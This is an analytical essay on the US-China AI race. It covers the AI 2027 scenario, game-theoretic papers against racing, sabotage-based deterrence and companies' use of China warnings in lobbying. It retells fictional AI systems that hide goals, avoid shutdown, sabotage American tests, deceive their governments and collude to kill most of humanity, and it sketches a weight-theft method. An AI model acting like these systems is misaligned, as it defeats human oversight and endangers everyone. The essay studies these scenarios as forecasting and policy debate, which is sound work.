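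China then has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and twice what it had a year earlier. Huawei supplied a little over half of the increase, smugglers 30% and legal imports the rest. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, which is already using its own models to speed up its research. Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

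China waits, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. In the web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the thieves use an insider's administrator access to get into about 25 servers that run the model. Each server sends out roughly 4% of the weights, or 100 gigabytes, at just under a gigabyte a second, which is slow enough not to stand out in the data centre's traffic. The transfer takes about two minutes, and the whole operation less than two hours. OpenBrain detects the theft too late. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main site from outside networks.

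| Date in the story | China's compute | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% of the world's | six months |
| August 2027 | 10%, against OpenBrain's 20% and 70% for all US companies | two months |
| November 2027, race ending | | three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | a fifth of OpenBrain's, after OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' chips | none |

By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 25 times as fast as people alone could, so a two-month lag equals about four years of human work. In 2026, when AI made the research about 1.5 times as fast, a six-month lag equaled only nine months. DeepCent's own AI speeds up its research tenfold, so DeepCent can be closer to OpenBrain in time than before and still be much further behind in ability.

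### Why the Chinese system turns on its makers

The misalignment comes from later training rather than from the stolen weights, since the forecasters guess that Agent-2 is mostly aligned. OpenBrain trains its models on long, difficult tasks and rewards success, but it can check their honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Elsewhere, a model that merely looks honest scores as well as one that is honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

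OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this in September 2027, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain uses up its lead rebuilding its AI so that people can read its reasoning in English. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same fault. But it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it needs an alignment method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. The Party succumbs to wishful thinking, and DeepCent, which has even less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had in August, picks a method that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work.

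In June 2028 American diplomats warn that the next model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run a set of American-designed tests in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been running security there.

In the race ending, where the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain much less about the Chinese system. They just give DeepCent-2 misaligned goals of its own. Chinese safety researchers see the danger, and in November 2027 they frighten the General Secretary into offering unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

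### The same bargain in both endings

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, OpenBrain's aligned superintelligence, in July 2028. It admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what it would get for betraying it. They divide the resources of space between them, and Safer-4 gets most because the American side is stronger. To enforce the deal, they design a new AI called Consensus-1, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. A public treaty serves as the cover story for the deal. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing the cover story. When protests break out in China around 2030, the Party's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

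The race ending has a similar deal, but in this one both AIs are deceiving their governments. DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5, OpenBrain's misaligned superintelligence, is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place, and they agree to support each other against humanity. Each persuades its country's armed forces that the other country is building terrible weapons, so both countries rush to build robots and factories. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace based on a joint successor, again called Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of both. A year later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

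Both endings of AI 2027 would be less plausible if the Chinese AI obeyed the Party. In the slowdown ending, the US would face a nuclear power with a loyal superintelligence, and would have to risk war or make real concessions. That happy ending therefore requires alignment to succeed in America and fail in China. In the race ending, Agent-5 would face a capable opponent with a strong motive to expose it. Agent-5 might still win because it has far more compute, so this ending depends less on Chinese misalignment.

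### How well the steps hold up

The theft is broadly plausible. The story uses RAND's five-level security scale, on which only the top two levels protect against a determined state, and OpenBrain has reached level three. In its summary, the AI Futures Project claims that no American developer is on track to be secure against such an attack by 2027. Aschenbrenner had given the same warning, though both are forecasters' judgements and neither rests on a known theft of a leading model. The details are less convincing, since the two editions disagree about how the thieves get the encryption keys. In the PDF edition they get them through the insider's access, while in the web edition they extract them by exploiting side effects of how the chip works. Public accusations against Chinese firms have mostly concerned distillation and smuggled chips rather than stolen weights. Stolen weights may also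 be worth less than people fear, because even in the story DeepCent is working at only half OpenBrain's pace six months later, mainly for lack of compute.

AI 2027 is better evidence for the danger of a close race than for any special Chinese recklessness. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a follower will skip safety work, but in the race ending OpenBrain skips it too, even though it is ahead. A ruling party obsessed with control might also be quicker than a company to halt a model it distrusted, and the General Secretary's fright in the race ending suggests that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought so too.

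The gap stays at months partly because of the theft. Without stolen weights and spies, DeepCent would have a slower AI and half of OpenBrain's compute, and would probably fall steadily behind. Alexander expected America to stay ahead in the near future, and his post on the subject, listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, is titled "Why America Wins". In the slowdown ending, China draws level only because OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model. The size of the gap is central to the plot because the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is just two months behind.

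The secret bargain is the part of the scenario with the least evidence. The two AIs would have some reason to make it, since a war would destroy resources they both want and a jointly designed successor would remove the need for trust. But "AI 2027" acknowledges that nobody could build such a successor today, and that doing so would first require a way to align superintelligences. DeepCent-2 would also have to make its offer while the Chinese state monitored it, perhaps through coded phrases in its public writing. Engineers in both countries would then have to make and install the new chips without discovering what the software was for. "AI 2027" compares forecasting this stage to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. Both endings depend on the bargain, so they deserve much less confidence than the chapters on 2025 and 2026.

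### AI 2027 with China cut out

Chinese coverage began within a day. An article by the AI news outlet 新智元 ("New Intelligence Era") appeared on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper, a news site based in Shanghai. It summarised the scenario in a timeline with every reference to China removed. The timeline went straight from automated programming in early 2026 to job losses late that year, leaving out the chapter "China Wakes Up" and the theft of Agent-2. A user of the video site Bilibili posted the first four parts of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles, but not the discussion of a race with China.

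Less prominent writers were bolder. One blogger retold the whole plot, including the theft and the threat to Taiwan, in a post labelled "science fiction", which had 24 readers after two weeks. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, users openly discussed China's role in a thread with more than 155,000 views. Many resented seeing their country as the villain, and some suspected the forecasters of trying to influence American policy. Another blogger kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that it had woken up ahead of schedule.

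The cuts probably came from cautious writers and editors, though outsiders can't rule out official instructions. The scenario's website remained accessible in China without special software, even though one ending has the Communist Party losing power. Censors evidently didn't consider it urgent to block, but that may only be because few people in China were reading it. The site's availability is therefore weak evidence of what the leadership thought about AGI.

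### The critics and the record so far

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a January 2026 Guardian article, reports two common objections. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, thought that AI would need many more practical skills and that real-world inertia would delay any complete transformation of society. Other critics objected in late 2025 that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, and that talk of extinction distracted people from the growing power of technology companies.

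The forecasters admitted from the start that much of the story was guesswork. They compared it to a war game about Taiwan, which is useful because it makes people work through the details, and they wanted predictions concrete enough for others to check. They also denied that the story relies on superhuman persuasion, since Agent-5 gets its way through ordinary lobbying and office politics.

They then checked their own predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Programming benchmarks had improved more slowly than they expected, while OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster. Their forecasts moved back and forth:

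- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had.
- By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines.

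METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of this at less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

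All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. Such large swings within a year are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one date. Still, the objection that nobody had seen AI speed up its own development no longer holds.

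In the scenario, the Chinese state has brought the leading laboratories together by the end of 2026 and sends over 90% of new chips to their joint project. In reality, the leading Chinese firms are still rivals with separate chips and investors. Yet the predicted six-month lag was close to Anthropic's May estimate of at least several months. Chinese firms have therefore stayed within months of the frontier without the national effort. The theft does not happen until February 2027 in the scenario.

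If AI research speeds up sharply in 2027 and China still hasn't mobilised, China's shortage of compute could turn a lag of months into a very large gap in ability. An American superintelligence might then have no DeepCent-2 to bargain with, and American developers would have less excuse for skipping precautions. If China stole a leading American model, the gap would shrink quickly.

### What the forecasters now propose

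Lifland and his co-authors warned in November that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. If China stole only the recipe, it would still need the compute to train a model. Aschenbrenner had used the danger of theft to argue for tighter security and a faster American project. Lifland and his co-authors use it to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies aren't on track to align such a system. The US also gains less from racing if China can steal the results, though America's much larger supply of compute would preserve some of its lead.

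The AI Futures Project described the kind of agreement it wants in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. The blog Planned Obsolescence described the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners and racing ahead. In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary wants a similar deal but can't get one.

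Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Washington would refuse the plan. It attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its firms to catch up, the concessions American politicians would find hardest to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance that a secret project would succeed under the agreement at less than 10%, and concluded that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of their blog replied that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. China's own laboratories would have to slow down too, and Beijing would face consequences if inspectors caught it cheating, but a government that expected to lose the race might still consider that a good trade.

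## 2025: if nobody can control it, does the country matter?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems both turn on their makers. Several papers written since December 2024 argue that this possibility is a reason not to race China at all:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers everyone, whichever country builds it.
2. Racing makes it more likely that nobody will control it, because developers have less time for precautions.
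3. So fear of a Chinese superintelligence is a poor reason to race.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose racing raised the risk of losing control by one percentage point and cut the chance of a world run from Beijing by thirty points. Someone who feared both could then sensibly choose to race. A good argument against racing has to show that racing adds a lot of danger, does little to stop China from winning, or would work less well than something else.

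### How the case for racing undermines itself

A month after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project, Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two assumptions behind a race: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then work out what else would be true if both assumptions held.

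One consequence is a danger of war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. It might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the US would have no need to hurry. It might not know about the US project, but data centres, electricity use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China would be more tempted to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the research.

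Rendall and colleagues think real governments may be less alert than this. Many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

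The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could overwhelm a nuclear power would be about the worst thing to lose control of, and it would probably also be harder to control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap. Control methods that worked on weaker systems are most likely to fail during such a leap, when engineers have the least time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, which limits their argument, because someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could double it and still not worry.

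The last danger they describe arises even if people can control the system. The few in command of it, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves Congress, the courts and voters little chance to check it.

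### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers turn this into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

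In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, about 11%. This is why they think inspections that are far from perfect could still make an agreement work.

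The numbers are invented, though, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, a country should hold back only if p is above 58%. A government that expects the winner to dominate it forever will therefore want much better inspections. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now that companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones.

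Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion in stages. They start from the prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter:

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
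| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They count five risks: a takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of obedient AGI, preventive war, a collapse caused by many smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. Addressing much of the rest requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is.

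Supporters of racing sometimes reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so faster progress helps them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails.

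Racing alone has less to offer if a decisive advantage requires a very wide gap in ability. An AI at level 30 on some scale of ability might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also narrow the gap by theft, distillation or sabotage. Even an intelligence explosion might not give the leader control of the world, since it could lose control of its own systems along the way.

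After these two changes, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation raises the payoff from 3 to 5, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate the chance of enough cooperation. However, they rate racing too highly elsewhere. Most of the risks they list would also threaten a country that raced alone, so they could have lowered the payoff for racing alone too.

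They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing would make Chinese racing more likely. So far, the evidence on Beijing's spending and chip policy supports the first claim. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to do so.

In their October 2026 paper with Rendall, they suggest that a country that learns how to align a superintelligence should share the method, even without a treaty, because no country gains from a rival losing control of one. The US did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method that stops a Chinese system from escaping control may also make it more obedient to the Party, so sharing the method reduces one of the two fears about China and increases the other.

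### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of racing can still point to Aschenbrenner's argument of June 2024 that a country in the lead can use some of that lead to take extra precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the US could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and that it would then want to use its lead this way. The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. These are good reasons to doubt that the US would use a lead well, but a careful country would still be better off with a long lead.

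A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival rather than speeding up. Chip controls, for example, take no time away from American safety researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as part of racing, which obscures the difference between the two approaches. Katzke and Futerman accept that the US could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Someone convinced by their argument could still support chip controls on China, though these may make Beijing more hostile and an agreement harder to reach.

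Another reply is that a less careful winner would be worse. If the most cautious developers stop and others don't, the danger remains and the cautious developers lose their influence over it. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum essay that favours an American lead, adds that because the US starts ahead, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing recklessly just when they most needed to slow down. This argument assumes that China would keep going at full speed without American models to learn from. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post from June 2026, compares the US to a tow truck driver who speeds up to stop the car being towed from catching up.

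The most serious reply is that a tyranny backed by an obedient superintelligence could be as permanent as extinction. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, soldiers refused to shoot, or a foreign army invaded. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not need soldiers and might have no foreign army to fear. People who want to avoid irreversible catastrophes therefore can't consider only loss of control. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind if the first atomic test set fire to the atmosphere.

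### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubted that officials would follow Compton. They feared that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the US to outcompete China in AI, Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no government would make a bid for dominance through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

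The proposal could stop a superintelligence without anyone having to know whether it would be obedient or uncontrolled. Under the proposal, an American crash programme would be as legitimate a target as a Chinese one.

But a government has to know when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas the training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this difficulty. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that deterrence depends on a capability threshold that rivals can detect and stop a project from crossing.

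Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several further problems. As companies protect their data centres better against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may become the only credible threat. Better algorithms would survive the bombing, so sabotage would only delay superintelligence. Deterrence would also work only if both governments believed in it, and one that didn't might end up in a war by mistake. Countries might even train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre powerful opponents, which could make those systems harder to control. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a confrontation over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear.

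Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. Countries would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and the proposal is meant to make that temptation more predictable. This is a good answer to people who object to the threat itself, but it doesn't make a dangerous training run easier to recognise. Deterrence might give countries time to reach an agreement, but it would be a poor permanent substitute for one.

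### Would Chinese control be worse?

Many arguments for racing assume that an AI under American control would be much better than one under Chinese control. Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had justified this assumption. Much of the discussion since has taken place on internet forums and consists mainly of argument and examples, with little systematic research.

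Erich Grunewald replied that people rarely choose between an American AGI and a Chinese one. They are more likely to be deciding whether China reaches AGI 3–6 months or 6–12 months after the US. The difference between the two governments therefore matters only as far as a policy changes which of them ends up in control.

**Political freedom.** The Party's conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong is strong evidence of how it treats people who can't resist it. The essay on a Party-dominated future suggests that rulers who could no longer lose power might tolerate more dissent, but it notes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed. The main danger it describes is that moral progress would stop. Concern for women, minorities and animals grew where people could challenge accepted views, and a permanent official ideology would prevent such challenges. The essay attributes this danger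 to the Party, not Chinese culture, and cites democratic Taiwan as evidence.

One reader of the essay, whose family has a history with the Party, was torn but leaned slightly towards a Chinese-dominated future. He worried about Western beliefs in eternal punishment. Another reader replied with a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, everlasting punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Such surveys are unreliable on abstract questions, and they reveal little about the people who would command a superintelligence.

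**Checks on power.** The US has independent courts, a free press and competitive elections. Before a superintelligence exists, these affect who gets to command it and whether the public hears about dangerous failures. Jackson Wagner, another participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, thought elections would give Americans several chances to change course before anything became permanent. Once a superintelligence exists, the checks may not survive, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. A president, a general or a chief executive would control the machine, rather than "democracy", and might not want to give it up. China has almost no such checks, though, so the US still has an advantage even if its own might fail.

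The case for American control is weaker on foreign policy. A participant in *About the US vs. China argument* described China as less interventionist and the US as readier to go to war, but wondered whether this was just because the US is more powerful. A superintelligence would remove that difference in power, so China's past restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave with one. China's claim to Taiwan is a reason for concern. People in other countries may not feel safe with either government, and a Gallup poll cited in the June 2026 post found that both had negative net approval worldwide.

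**Attitudes to risk.** The June 2026 post argues that the Party's obsession with power might make it quicker to stop a rogue AI, which it would see as a threat to its rule. China has already put other goals ahead of speed by refusing Nvidia chips and publicising court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. But a Chinese engineer who noticed a problem would have to report it privately to superiors, who might not want to hear it. The engineer could be punished for going public. Wagner also thought that far fewer people in China were working on aligning a superintelligence.

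The post concludes that a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse than an American one. That is more plausible if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because a party determined never to lose power has a strong reason to switch off a system that disobeys it. The party would have an equally strong reason to use an obedient system against its own people. If control is likely to work, the evidence on freedom and checks on power favours the US, though perhaps not by enough to justify a large extra risk of losing control.

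### When racing stops being worthwhile

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. The government expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will accept the 10% risk and build. But they argue that China's choice depends partly on what the US does.

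A slightly fuller example shows which estimates matter. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose somebody will build a superintelligence either way, and give American control a value of 100 and loss of control a value of 0. If the US holds back, the risk of losing control is 20%, and if control holds, the US has a 60% chance of being in charge and China 40%. If the US races, the risk rises to 30%, but its chance of being in charge rises to 90%. Chinese control has a value of v, which people can fill in for themselves:

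Racing: 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × v) = 63 + 0.07v

Holding back: 0.8 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × v) = 48 + 0.32v

Racing and holding back are equally good when v, the value someone gives Chinese control, is 60. Someone who gives it 20 should race, since racing is worth 64.4 and holding back 54.4. Someone who gives it 80 should hold back, since racing is worth 68.6 and holding back 73.6.

The calculation can also start from v and find the highest risk of losing control at which racing is still worthwhile. The last column assumes that the US has an 80% chance of being in charge even if it holds back:

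| Value of Chinese control | Highest acceptable risk, if holding back leaves the US a 60% chance | The same, if it leaves an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 22% |
| 50 | 33% | 24% |
| 20 | 41% | 27% |
| 0 (as bad as loss of control) | 47% | 29% |
| −50 (worse than loss of control) | 62% | 34% |

With the 60% chance, someone who strongly dislikes the Party could accept twice the original risk. With the 80% chance, a rise from 20% to 30% is too much even for someone who considers Chinese control as bad as losing control. How much racing changes who is likely to win therefore matters as much as how bad Chinese rule would be. China's shortage of chips makes the 80% column more realistic for now. If Chinese spies could steal the leading model anyway, racing would achieve even less.

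A risk of war or an agreement to hold back would also weaken the case for racing. Suppose someone values Chinese control at 20 and assumes the 60% chance. If racing brings a 5% chance of a war as bad as loss of control, the highest risk of losing control they could accept from racing falls from 41% to 38%. If they assume the 80% chance instead, an agreement that halved the risk of losing control while holding back, to 10%, would lower that limit from 27% to 18%.

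*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to reach a similar result for rival superpowers. If losing control would be bad enough, a moratorium is in each country's own interest, even if neither cares about the rest of humanity. In the example, someone might set loss of control at −100 instead of 0, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. If Chinese control stays at 20 and the chance at 60%, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 41% to 30%, the same risk that racing was assumed to bring.

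## 2018 to 2026: who tells the story of a race, and what the telling does

Whether it makes sense to race China depends partly on how hard China is racing. Few Americans can judge that themselves, so they rely on officials, journalists and the people who build AI. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the race itself a fiction.

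### Who built the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) deals with a strong version of the race narrative, in which an intelligence explosion gives the leader a permanent advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the essay at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI might at some point make such a permanent lead possible. But a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds hardly anyone outside the West describing AI this way. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who warn about China would gain from what they recommend. He concludes that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote.

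In April 2026 he followed this with *When the chips are down*, written with the journalists Yi-Ling Liu and Shakeel Hashim and with Coleman Snell. The paper traces how technology companies and investors used the narrative to get what they wanted from Washington. Liu's article for Transformer, based largely on the paper, draws on advertisements, essays, congressional testimony, companies' submissions to the government, political donations and interviews with China specialists.

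These examples show that American companies and investors spread the story of a race and used it to ask for favours, but not how much difference they made. To judge that, we would also need to look at the lobbying in which nobody mentioned China, which the examples leave out.

Who started the story is less clear. Liu herself dates American fears to the Chinese plan of 2017. The prospect of permanent dominance came from Bostrom, and American writers later applied it to China. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher interviewed by UCLA DataX, describes watching a story about an AI arms race turn into one about an AGI arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's term "constructed" is therefore well supported if it means that Americans portrayed an industrial plan as a bid for superintelligence, but less so if it means that there was no serious competitor until companies invented one.

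Governments also played a large part in telling the story of a race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that officials and policy commentators largely drive the Cold War framing, because they consider AI's military uses vital to national security. The story is also less purely American than it was. Alibaba now openly aims for superintelligence. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings discussion hosted by Hass, accepted that some people in both countries see a race, but found the framework too simple.

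### What companies said about China, and what they wanted

Most of the cases below come from Liu's article. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on how the race argument is used against regulation, is the source for OpenAI's phrase about 2030.

| When | Who | The claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars from the government |
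| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Its companies would pull ahead if Congress restricted uses such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | It was spending three times as much on AI as the US | Faster adoption of AI by the armed forces |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | It would "take the lead on AI" | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests |
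| January 2025 | Wang, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | Its AI was surging, and America "must win the AI war" | Trump's support for a five-point plan |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, commenting on Trump's AI Action Plan | The Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | It would "surge ahead" | No patchwork of state AI laws |
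| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would give it "global AI superiority" | The election of sympathetic candidates |

Altman's claim, which he made to American intelligence officials, looks the worst in hindsight. One of those officials later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google's own submission referred to a "global AI competition" and Anthropic's to China's efforts to build powerful systems with military uses.

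Defence companies had the most direct interest. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The podcast Computer Says Maybe argues that "beat China" works as a blank cheque for military AI. The timing fits that argument but doesn't prove that the warnings won the contracts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where both armies came to depend on drones, gave the Pentagon another reason to spend more.

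The argument also spread to ordinary regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, found people using it against antitrust enforcement and privacy law and in favour of public support for the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses frequently brought up rivalry between nations and several senators then took up the theme. China could be an argument against regulation whether its own rules were too strict or too loose. One witness at the hearings, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned Congress against copying Chinese regulation, while Zuckerberg had worried that Chinese firms would benefit from different rules.

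Samm Sacks of the think tank New America exaggerated when she told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2025 technology lobbyists wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and advertisements for it warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Governor Newsom did veto SB 1047, but he mainly objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

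Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't catch up. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, agreed with Nvidia that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. They can't all be right, so a listener learns little from a mention of China about which policy would help.

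### The money behind the story and its critics

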